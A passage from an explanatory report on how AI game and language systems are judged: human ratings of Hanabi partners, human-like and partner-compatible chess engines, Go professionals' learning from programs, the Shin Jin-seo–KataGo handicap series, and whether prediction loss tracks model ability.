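The evidence about blatant mistakes is better because it doesn't depend only on correlations. Players could click a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable, and the researchers deliberately gave no examples of what to mark. Of the clicks after a partner played a card, 43 per cent followed a card that hints had already shown to be unplayable. Of the clicks after a partner discarded a card, 13 per cent followed a card that hints had shown to be playable. People seem to forgive a partner more readily for a low score than for ignoring a hint it has just been given.

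The larger study also shows that strong programs, including learned ones, can be good partners, contrary to the impression left by the first study. People gave some of their highest ratings to programs trained by off-belief learning. In ordinary self-play, a program comes to interpret each hint in light of its partner's habits, which is how private codes build up. Off-belief learning starts with a program that uses only what the cards and hints literally establish. A second-level program then learns to play well with the first, a third with the second, and so on, which leaves much less room for arbitrary codes. The fourth-level program averaged 24.2 with a copy of itself, the best of the eight, and people liked it too. Other-Play and the related Any-Play had the best scores with unrelated programs but low ratings from people.

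SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings in the second study. The paper presents this as agreement with the 2021 result, but in 2021 people clearly preferred SmartBot. Participants' experience may explain the difference. In the 2021 study, 19 of the 29 participants counted as experts, and the novices rated the two about equally. The second study recruited mostly from a general pool of volunteers.

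A later German study, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), compared programs with a human partner. In it, 94 students played two games each with another student, a rule-based program and a learned one. On a six-point scale of how cooperative the partner seemed, the other student averaged 4.1, the rule-based program 3.7 and the learned program 2.4. The students found out whether they had played a person or a program before they filled in the questionnaire, which could account for the small gap between the human partner and the rule-based program, but not for the large gap between the two programs. However, the learned program had trained only with the same rule-based program, which made it easy to beat in this comparison.

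### Does it matter which partner people prefer?

Someone who cares about results might discount the players' preferences. Three people in the 2021 study each reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one short of perfect. Over three games, their totals were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Yet all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. If the aim of Hanabi is to score points, these players misjudged which partner was better for them, and developers who followed their preferences would have built a worse one.

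The weak link between score and rating in the 2025 study doesn't seem to come from a lack of incentive to score well, since people earned a dollar for every point of their average score. But their stated preferences didn't affect their pay. Letting people choose their partner for further paid games would be a better test.

People's preferences arguably should also count in judging a partner. Most people play Hanabi for fun, so it matters whether they enjoy playing with a partner, and the score doesn't measure that. In a workplace, preference matters for a more practical reason, because a partner that people stop cooperating with will do badly over time, even if it plays reasonably well over three games. A few people in the 2021 study had already stopped trying. Ratings can also mislead when developers train systems to raise them, but nobody had trained the programs in this study on these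 ratings.

The questionnaires seem reasonably sound as measures of opinion. Attig and colleagues found that answers to their 14 questions were consistent with one another, and that the ratings correlated with how competent, trustworthy and understandable people found the partner. This makes it likely that the scale measures perceived cooperation. But these are all opinions, so they don't show whether a better-rated partner benefits people more.

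Partners can also be judged by the points they score with people, regardless of which ones people prefer. In 2021 the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held a contest in which 21 people played Hanabi with seven programs that had never played with them. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winner, Cyclone, which averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an off-belief program from the same family that people liked in the 2025 study. Cyclone is much weaker than the off-belief program in self-play, where it averages only about 20 points.

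Kantack built the program in two steps. The first was a model of a human player, which weighed 12 considerations, such as the value of playing a playable card. Its weights were chosen to reproduce 376 of Kantack's own decisions, and it picked the same move as Kantack 64 per cent of the time. A second version then adjusted its weights to score well alongside that model. It discarded more than a human would, apparently so that its partner could discard less, and put over six times as much weight on its partner playing a playable card. Practising with a copy of itself would not train a program to compensate for human weaknesses in this way.

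So even by points alone, self-play strength is a poor guide to who makes the best partner for a person. Average score can also differ from what players want. During training, Cyclone learned to give up on a high card late in the game when the pile was unlikely to reach it, which raises the average score. But *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that people playing online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. Players like that want a 25, so a partner who throws away a 5 to gain a point on average has a different goal from theirs.

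### A chess engine that plays like a person

As chess engines grew stronger, playing against them became less fun and less instructive, so chess websites weakened them, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they search. A beginner can beat these weakened engines, but players had long suspected that they don't play like beginners.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this on games from the website Lichess. They sorted players into nine bands by rating, took about 500,000 positions from each, and checked whether an engine chose the move the person had played. Versions of Stockfish, then the leading chess engine, matched 33 to 41 per cent of the moves. All of them, even the weakest, matched strong players more often than weak ones. The version that searched deepest predicted a weak player's moves better than one weakened to that player's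 level.

Leela, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's self-taught chess player AlphaZero, did no better at resembling a particular kind of player. Its strongest version matched people's moves 46 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested weaker copies saved early in its training, and the weakest matched at best 26 per cent, because a half-trained engine makes different mistakes from people.

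The same researchers then built Maia, whose network is similar to Leela's but learned from human games instead of self-play. Each of its nine versions was trained on 12 million games between players in one rating band to predict the next human move. The versions correctly predicted between 46 and 53 per cent of moves, and each did best on players close to its band. Adding look-ahead, which is essential to a strong engine, lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

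Similar ratings therefore mean that an engine and a person would score about equally against each other, but they are very weak evidence that the two play alike. Maia plays much more like a person, and it achieved this through prediction, the other measure of success this report considers. The study did not test whether people enjoy playing Maia more or learn more from it. Its higher match rate is only a reason to expect that they would, and finding out would take an experiment with players.

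### Losing alone and winning in company

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested which strong engine makes the best partner for a weak one. Using Maia as a stand-in for an ordinary player made it possible to run thousands of games. The teams played in two formats. In the tag-team format, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners can't consult. In hand and brain, which is also popular with human players, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chooses which knight to move and where.

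The opposing team was always Leela, playing at a superhuman level, with its own copy of Maia. Both copies imitated players rated 1100, roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess. Against this team the researchers tried three new strong partners:

- Tree is Maia itself with a search added, so it looks ahead by imagining moves that a weak player would make.
- Expector considers who might make the next two moves, or which move its hand might choose, and picks the option with the best average chance of winning.
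- Attuned is Leela after further training on 10,000 games in one of the team formats.

The table shows the percentage of available points each won, with a draw counting as half. The last column is for ordinary one-against-one chess with Leela.

| Partner for Maia | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 (tag-team version), 4.5 (hand-and-brain version) |
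| A second Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

Tree has almost no chance against Leela on its own, but beats it in both team formats. The bottom row rules out the explanation that a weak partner just needs another weak partner. Strength still matters a lot, but past some point, giving up some of it makes for a better partner.

In the tag-team games, Expector played slightly weaker moves than Leela, but its Maia partner played much better than Leela's did. An average move by Expector lowered its team's winning chances by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for one of Leela's. The Maia paired with Expector lost 3.37 points per move, while the one paired with Leela lost 4.21. Human experts do something similar. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain, he often picks a worse move that suits his partner.

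Part of the gain comes from exploiting the other team's weak player, since a position that is hard for Maia hurts whichever team has to play it. Expector won 62.5 per cent when the researchers limited it to setting traps, and 57 per cent when they limited it to helping its partner, which was still enough to beat Leela. Tree's success at hand and brain seems to come mostly from traps, because its choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse.

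The benefit also depends on predicting the partner's moves accurately. The researchers paired Expector, still using a general Maia model for its predictions, with imitations of 23 individual Lichess players. It beat Leela's team by a clear margin with 18 of them, though the median score fell to 53.3 per cent. With a weakened Stockfish that played at Maia's level but in a different style, it lost, scoring 44 per cent. Matching a partner's strength isn't enough if the engine predicts the wrong moves. No human played in any of these games, so the results show that a stronger chess engine can be a worse partner, and how, but not how large the effect would be with people.

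### Turning strength into lessons

A partner should avoid moves you can't follow up, but a teacher is most useful when it knows something you don't. A very strong player therefore has an obvious advantage as a teacher, if anyone can extract what it knows.

A very strong player may be difficult to learn from. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early stages of processing. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper stages, which contribute more to its strength. The network may be using ideas that people lack, or it may just represent familiar ones in a form that is harder to read. In either case, a student can't find out the reason for a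 move by asking the network.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract lessons anyway. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen and compared it with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

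v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step of the line. In other words, v picks out something that the chosen line has more of. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality goes the other way.) Each such v is a candidate concept, and other positions that satisfy the same inequality serve as examples of it.

To find which candidate concepts were useful for teaching, the researchers gave examples of each one to an early, weaker copy of AlphaZero and tested whether it improved on new examples of the same concept. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because these were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, which left fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

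The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

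The numbers are very small, and no comparison group studied other puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. A correct answer also meant agreeing with AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as playing better against people. Still, it is impressive that players at this level learned anything from a few dozen puzzles. The result supports the limited claim that a very strong program can contain lessons for the best human players. Extracting these lessons took a new method and a great deal of filtering, neither of which AlphaZero needed to win.

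One of the puzzles shows why asking people what they like would be a bad way to choose such lessons. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated to e3. The detour tempts the pawn forward, which weakens the black king's position enough for White to sacrifice the queen later, but it looks like a waste of time. In another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster called a key idea in AlphaZero's plan "not natural". Someone who rated moves by how sensible they looked would probably have rated both plans poorly, much as observers first did with AlphaGo's Move 37.

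Hamade and colleagues point out that people often copy an engine's recommended move and then can't follow it up. A world champion can learn from a queen sacrifice that pays off many moves later, but a club player rated 1100 who tries it will most likely just lose the queen.

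## What did Go players gain and lose once machines could win?

The chess grandmasters studied AlphaZero's puzzles in an experiment. Professional Go players began studying machine play in a similar way as part of their ordinary work in 2017, when strong Go programs first became available to the public. How much they have gained or lost depends partly on what they wanted from the game, which may not have been to win.

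### Why people try to win

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts. The player tries to bring about a state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a golf ball being in a hole. The rules allow certain means. They forbid more efficient ones, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand. The player accepts these restrictions because they make the activity possible. In Go, the most efficient way to reach a winning position is now to copy a program's moves during the game, but by Suits's definition somebody who does that is no longer playing Go.

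In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen builds on Suits and distinguishes achievement play from striving play. In achievement play, people play because winning is worth something to them. In striving play, they take up the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. They have to try, because a half-hearted game offers no struggle, but they can drop the aim when the game ends. Nguyen's examples include party games like Twister, where the fun is in falling over, but only if everyone is trying to stay up. Two friends who play each other every week might also try hard in each game but agree not to study in between, so that their games stay close. If they cared only about winning, neither would have a reason not to study.

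Players try to win during a game, but winning is often not why they play. Striving players, who play for the struggle, lose nothing when a machine can beat everyone, as long as they can still find a challenging game, and they gain nothing from the machine's victories alone.

This account fits club players better than professionals. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) puts the prize money of leading Go players at upwards of $100,000, and a professional who keeps losing will win little of it. Spectators also care who wins. Nguyen's distinction allows for this, since one person can want both the struggle and the prize. But professionals and their fans care mostly about results between people, and those kept their value after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

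### Did people get better at Go?

Like Elo ratings, results between people can't show whether everyone has improved. A program stronger than all of them provides an outside standard.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the human had played. The quality of the human's decision was then

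100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the human's gives 49, the human's move scores 97. After allowing for differences between players, the average quality of human moves hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

The researchers measured a game's novelty by finding the first move at which its sequence of moves matched no earlier game in the database, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that first differed at move 10 therefore scored 50. Novelty tends to fall over time because a growing database contains more sequences, but it jumped after 2016.

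New moves also became better. Before 2016 they were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which almost closed the gap. Each game has only one new move by this definition, so if a game supplies 60 moves, the new ones directly account for about 3 per cent of the total improvement. The paper's title gives novelty a lot of credit for such a small direct share. An early new move might lead to better moves later, but the researchers acknowledge they have not shown that novelty caused the improvement.

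The researchers also considered whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other moves also improved after 2016. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer matched any earlier game on record. They concluded that memorisation could not fully explain the improvement.

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale (2025) finds these tests unconvincing. Go players memorise sequences for one corner, and early in the game the corners hardly affect one another, so the whole board can be new while every corner is familiar. At move 7, one of the writer's practice games reached a position that wasn't in a database of 80,000 games, yet through move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for that corner. Early positions also often have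 more than ten almost equally good moves, and professionals know many of the other moves that programs rate highly. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may therefore also come from memory. This is a strong objection because the tests treat a new board position as an unfamiliar decision.

The improvement also seems to stop after the opening. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. The gap between their moves and those of Leela Zero, a free Go program, narrowed for the first 50 moves of each game but did not visibly change for moves 51 to 140. A full game lasts about 240 moves, and tuesdaybornwhale estimates making only five to ten real decisions in the first 60 moves.

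Measuring moves by win rate also makes the opening look more important. White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, White's chance of winning from an empty board is 60 per cent with 7.5 extra points and 44 per cent with 6.5. A one-point mistake can therefore lower a player's win rate by 16 percentage points in an even game, but barely changes it once the game is decided.

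The measure reflects real differences in play. In the 2020 study, the average gap between a player's moves and the program's was 3.4 percentage points for winners and 3.9 for losers. The study also covered the games of a 13-year-old professional who later admitted to using a program in an online match. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.0 points in that match and 2.4 in her other games. So professionals probably open better than they used to, but there is little evidence up to 2020 that they play the rest of the game better.

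### Moves with and without reasons

With AlphaGo, players could study only the moves it had played. Leela Zero, released in October 2017, and the study tools built around it let players set up any position. They could then see the program's candidate moves, its estimate of the chance of winning after each, and the continuation it predicted. In the 2020 study, human moves hardly improved between AlphaGo's victory over Lee and Leela Zero's release, but improved markedly afterwards.

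South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Players serving when the programs appeared had little time to study and no powerful computers, and their moves did not improve. After the study tools came out, other players' average gap narrowed by 0.28 percentage points relative to theirs. When players had only AlphaGo's moves, the difference was 0.08 points and not statistically significant. There was also no significant difference between players who served in 2015 and those who didn't, which makes it less likely that military service itself explains the result.

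They conclude that players learned from seeing the AI's reasoning, not just its moves. The evidence that access to the tools helped is fairly good, but it doesn't show which feature mattered. Players could also test their own ideas, review their own games and study unlimited examples, any of which may have helped. The reasoning they saw consisted of win rates and expected continuations, which aren't reasons in the everyday sense. Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World* points out that an AI can show you a better move but can't explain why it is better.

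AlphaGo could already beat anyone, so its win rate didn't show how little players would learn from its moves alone. Strength also isn't the only reason KataGo is useful as a teacher. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse says players took to KataGo because it estimates who is ahead in points, which is how people judge a game. Earlier programs gave only a chance of winning.

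### New openings, and fewer of them

Go players have spent centuries refining standard corner sequences, called joseki, that leave both sides about equally well off. Choi and colleagues tracked these sequences in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining each as the first eight alternating moves in the corner where play begins. The sequence that became the most popular was almost unknown before 2017, but soon afterwards it made up 18.7 per cent of all those played. By Go programs' estimates, the new sequences leave the two sides more evenly balanced than the old ones did.

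Variety fell at the same time. The combined share of the four most common patterns had been between 8 and 13 per cent for years, but it rose to 37 per cent. The researchers' concentration index, which adds up the squares of all the patterns' shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. That is equivalent to a fall from about 200 equally popular patterns to about 20.

The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that using moves that come without an explanation takes great skill. Top players may also prepare more thoroughly, since they have the most to win.

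The rise in novelty is compatible with the fall in variety because the two studies compared different things. Shin and colleagues compared whole-board play in each game with everything played before it, while Choi and colleagues compared corner patterns with others played in the same year. Both results follow if professionals abandon the old corner patterns together, take up the same new ones and combine them in different ways.

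How much of a loss this is depends on what the old variety was worth. Some of it consisted of inferior moves that players gave up once they could see the harm. But Choi and colleagues think players also put the program's number ahead of their own styles and preferences, an example of what Nguyen calls value capture. The narrowing they measured is limited to the opening. They found that players now spend less time on standard patterns and more on the later stages, where preparing with a program helps little. Morse thinks AI has actually made openings more flexible, because players learned from it that they can break off a pattern at any point if another part of the board matters more.

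### What players say about art, access and work

The other changes are harder to measure, and most of the evidence for them is testimony. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (Michelle Kim, MIT Technology Review, February 2026) describes several of them. In *Article*, the forum user towforce (2026) quotes the passage in which Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, says he learned Go as an art and that it has become a "mind sport". Lee adds that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

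Copying is common. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), which gives the same account as Kim's article, describes professionals training to reproduce AI moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand them. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, spends more than ten hours a day with AI, and that 37.5 per cent of his moves match the AI's recommendation, against an average of 28.5 per cent. A match doesn't prove copying, though, because two good players will often choose the same move. In the 2023 study, 40 per cent of opening moves matched KataGo's, even though most of the years it covered came before KataGo existed.

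Lee objects to where the moves come from, so measuring how good they are can't refute him. If Go was a way for players to express their own ideas, a better move they copied may be worth less to them than a worse one they thought of themselves. Lee is only one retired champion, and other professionals may not feel this way. But players' own testimony is the most direct evidence of whether Go still feels like an art.

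Lee also thinks AI has improved players' ability. 장 (2026) reports in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* that in September 2026 Lee described the difference in skill between himself and Shin Jin-seo as that between heaven and earth, and said Go had shown that people's abilities rise quickly as they learn from AI. In his 2024 recollections, published by Google as *8 years later*, Lee says Go became even more popular in Korea after the AlphaGo match, a claim Google had an interest in publishing. One can consistently think that players have become much stronger and that the game has lost something.

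Access to good training is probably the most widely shared gain. Top professionals used to have an advantage because they could study new strategies with one another, but now anyone can consult a program stronger than all of them. Fanatical Futurist credits this access with helping more women climb the rankings, and Nordic Go Dojo hopes it will someday allow a player from outside Asia to become world champion. The explanation for the women's rise is plausible, since programs are open to people the old study groups left out, but it is a reporter's inference. Testing it would require comparing women's results before and after 2017 while accounting for other changes in the game. Equal access also doesn't ensure equal learning, since top players changed their openings much more than other players did.

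The same programs compete with human teachers. Nordic Go Dojo quotes a writer named Lee (not Lee Sedol) as saying that "the demand for pro-level teaching games and private lessons has plummeted." Its author finds this believable, especially in Asia, and thinks some teachers may now struggle to make a living. The author also thinks students are making a mistake, because good teachers can offer things that AI can't. Unlike the loss of art, this loss could be measured from lesson bookings or teachers' incomes, but its size is still unknown.

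### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He played Black and had two stones on the board before White's first move, and White received half a point of komi instead of the usual 6.5 or 7.5. Morse values Black's total advantage at about 18 points.

The time limits also favoured Shin Jin-seo. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turn. According to Morse, the organisers had also turned down some of the features that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games.

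Shin Jin-seo played KataGo with an 18-point handicap in his favor. He lost the first game after KataGo's second move upset all his preparation, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, is misleading because it doesn't mention the handicap. Shin lost about 14 points of his head start over the second game and 7 over the third, so the series gives no reason to think that a human can beat KataGo on even terms.

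The result was still impressive. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites the Korean news agency Yonhap as saying that people in the Go world would have counted a single win as a success. Morse says that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90 per cent of its games against professionals with the same two-stone handicap. A player with a 10 per cent chance in each game would win at least two out of three less than 3 per cent of the time. But FineArt's games were casual, with only a minute per move, so some of the difference may come from the longer time limit, Shin Jin-seo's preparation or KataGo's weaker settings. Since no top professional played AlphaGo on these terms in 2016, the series also can't show how much humans have improved since then.

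The second game does show a use for memorised openings. Shin Jin-seo chose a long, complicated corner sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says that KataGo treated it as a difficult fight in which a human would go wrong, but Shin Jin-seo had already learned the answers by studying with KataGo. Filling the board this way would help less without a lead to protect. Morse thinks Shin Jin-seo can calculate sequences at least as well as KataGo, and that the program's real advantage is judging which of the resulting positions is better. If so, this may help explain why professionals have improved so little in the middle of the game, where they can't look up the program's judgement beforehand.

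The handicap gave Shin Jin-seo a contest he could hardly have had in an even game against KataGo, and it gave the audience a result worth waiting for. The sponsors hope to hold the match every year and plan to strengthen KataGo's settings for the next one. Morse expects the two-stone handicap to stay for now, but thinks the organisers may reduce it if Shin Jin-seo wins again.

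## What does predicting the next word well show about a language model?

Researchers can test a language model with any text it has not seen, whereas they need an opponent to test a game program. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, tested people the same way in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, using 26 letters and the space. After a wrong guess, Shannon gave the right character and the person moved on. In one passage, the person correctly guessed 89 of 129 characters, or 69 per cent.

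In another version, the person kept guessing until they were right, and Shannon wrote down how many guesses each character took. He pointed out that the person's identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from those numbers alone. Most of the numbers are ones, so the list takes up much less space than the text. Shannon estimated that each character of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information for a reader who has seen the previous 100 characters. If all 27 characters were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits.

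A language model can take the twin's place. If the sender and the receiver of a message both have the same model, a token to which it gives probability p takes about −log2(p) bits to send, so a token with a probability of a quarter takes about 2 bits. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that the total for a text is the same quantity as the prediction loss, apart from the base of the logarithm. They divide this total by the number of characters to get bits per character, so that they can compare models that split text into different tokens. The best of the three models that Shlegeris and colleagues tested on the Pile had a perplexity of 12.5, or 3.6 bits per token. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 0.9 bits per character. This is within Shannon's range, though the comparison is loose because his text had no capitals,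 digits or punctuation.

### Why prediction might take understanding

Several researchers have long held that compressing text well and being intelligent are closely related, or even the same thing. Huang and colleagues trace the belief to Matt Mahoney, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, among others. In 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia, hoping that winning it would require progress in AI.

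Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, illustrated the idea with a detective novel in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the murderer. To predict the name well, a reader has to have followed the plot and weighed the clues. A shorter example is the text "The train left at 14:50 and took 85 minutes, so it arrived at 16:". Grammar and general knowledge of timetables narrow the next token down to a number below 60, but working out that it is 15 requires addition.

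Language models seem to learn what prediction requires, at least for grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) contrasts older systems, which used rules of sentence structure written by experts, with language models, which learn such structure without being explicitly taught it.

The argument is strongest for a perfect predictor, and real models are not perfect. Suppose a murder mystery has 100,000 tokens and eight equally likely suspects. When the murderer is named, a model that has identified the murderer with certainty has a loss ln(8), or about 2.08, lower than a model that gives each suspect equal probability. Averaged over the whole book, the difference is only about 0.00002, which the second model could easily make up by predicting commas slightly better. A model might also predict the name correctly because its training data included reviews of the book. The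 best reply is that once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, further reductions in loss have to come from harder tokens, including those that depend on facts or reasoning. This makes it plausible that a falling loss brings new abilities, but we can't infer from it which ones will appear, or at what loss.

### People at the same game

In a 2022 test, people were worse than early language models at predicting the next token, which one might not expect if good prediction takes understanding. Shlegeris and colleagues built a website where players worked through passages from web pages, guessing each token before seeing the right one. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent right. GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, got 56 per cent on the same material. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player.

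Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, and their accuracy was between 26 and 32 per cent. Some of the gap between people and models comes from tokens that are fragments of words. Counting only whole-word tokens brought people considerably closer to the models. But that filter also removes many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from removing the fragments.

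Language models are trained to assign probabilities to all possible next tokens rather than guess one, so the researchers also tried to estimate people's perplexity. Since nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small model, and rated how likely each was on a scale from 1 to 99 per cent. The perplexity estimated from their answers was worse than that of the smallest version of GPT-2. This is weaker evidence than the guessing game, because some players found the scoring hard to understand and people are generally bad at stating probabilities, which can make their perplexity much worse.

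In 2022 people were still far more useful than language models at most work, and they wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to spread its probability over everything that might come next, which rewards knowing things like how often a surname appears on the web. Models therefore overtook people at prediction well before they could do much of people's work. As with the boat race in CoastRunners, the same score can mean different things for a person and a machine, so a model that predicts better than a person may still understand much less.

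### Lower loss and higher scores

Comparing models with one another gives much better support for the measure. Developers have relied since 2020 on scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls as models and their training data grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal settings), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If a were 0.3, making the model ten times larger would halve the second term. Each further halving would take another tenfold increase, so progress is steady but increasingly expensive.

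The pattern is easy to miss in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues could not see it when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 combinations they recovered it accurately from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. However, a scaling law predicts only the loss, not whether the larger model is also better at anything else.

Huang and colleagues tested this with 31 publicly available models from different organisations. They measured each model's bits per character on recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, chosen to be newer than the models' training data. They compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was −0.93, so scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. A model's average score typically differed from the line by about 3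 percentage points.

The text used to measure loss has to suit the skill being tested, because the link was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with loss on general web pages. They left Alibaba's Qwen models, which scored above the trend line, out of the mathematics comparison because the models gave suspiciously high probabilities to the benchmark questions, a sign that the questions had been in their training data. Leaving out outliers also makes a fit look better. Comparing scores with loss on fresh text can therefore help to identify models that were trained on the test questions.

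*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) later found a curved relationship between loss and scores on coding tests. Newer coding models at first showed no clear correlation on the original coding tests, and some failed for trivial reasons, such as leaving the answer blank. StarCoder2-3B left 136 answers blank on one benchmark, but only one after brief training on how to set out an answer, so a model can have an ability without showing it to a user. With that training and a wider range of tests, loss had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. This means that each equal drop in loss multiplies the score by about the same factor, which adds more points when the score is already high. The researchers chose the logarithm after comparing it with a straight-line fit, and individual tasks such as repairing faulty code followed the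 curve less closely.

Benchmarks are also proxies, and few studies have compared perplexity with the opinions of people who might use a model's output. Howell, Christian and colleagues (2023), in *The economic trade-offs of large language models*, asked customer-service agents at a retailer to judge suggested replies in 287 conversations. The agents said they would use 69 per cent of GPT-3's replies as they stood, 58 per cent of those from a model by the company Cohere, 57 per cent of those from a small GPT-2 and 77 per cent of those that human agents had actually sent. They were more likely to say they would use replies with lower perplexity.

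This is thin support for prediction loss as a measure of usefulness. The link was significant when the researchers pooled the three models but not within any one of them, so it may reflect little more than differences between three products. It was also weak, since a fall in perplexity from 7.1 to 1.9 on the fitted line raises expected use only from 59.5 to 64.7 per cent. And the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to its own replies, which can be high for a bland reply, rather than how well it predicted what human agents wrote. Agents rated GPT-3's replies the most usable of the three, but GPT-3 would have saved the retailer slightly less per message than the small GPT-2 (4.24 cents against 4.47) because its replies cost 1.09 cents each to generate, compared with 0.0011 cents for GPT-2's.

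### Equal loss, unequal models

Loss does not capture everything that matters about a model. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that two models with the same loss can differ in how well they do other tasks. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, and trained models almost to that level. Larger models then did better on other tasks than smaller ones with practically the same loss. Models also kept improving on those tasks when training continued after the loss had levelled off.

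The better models were "flatter", meaning small changes to their parameters raised the loss less. Most of these models filled in blanks instead of predicting the next word, and researchers at the time could not train a model on real text to anywhere near the minimum loss. The experiment therefore shows that loss can fail to measure something important, but not that it usually does.

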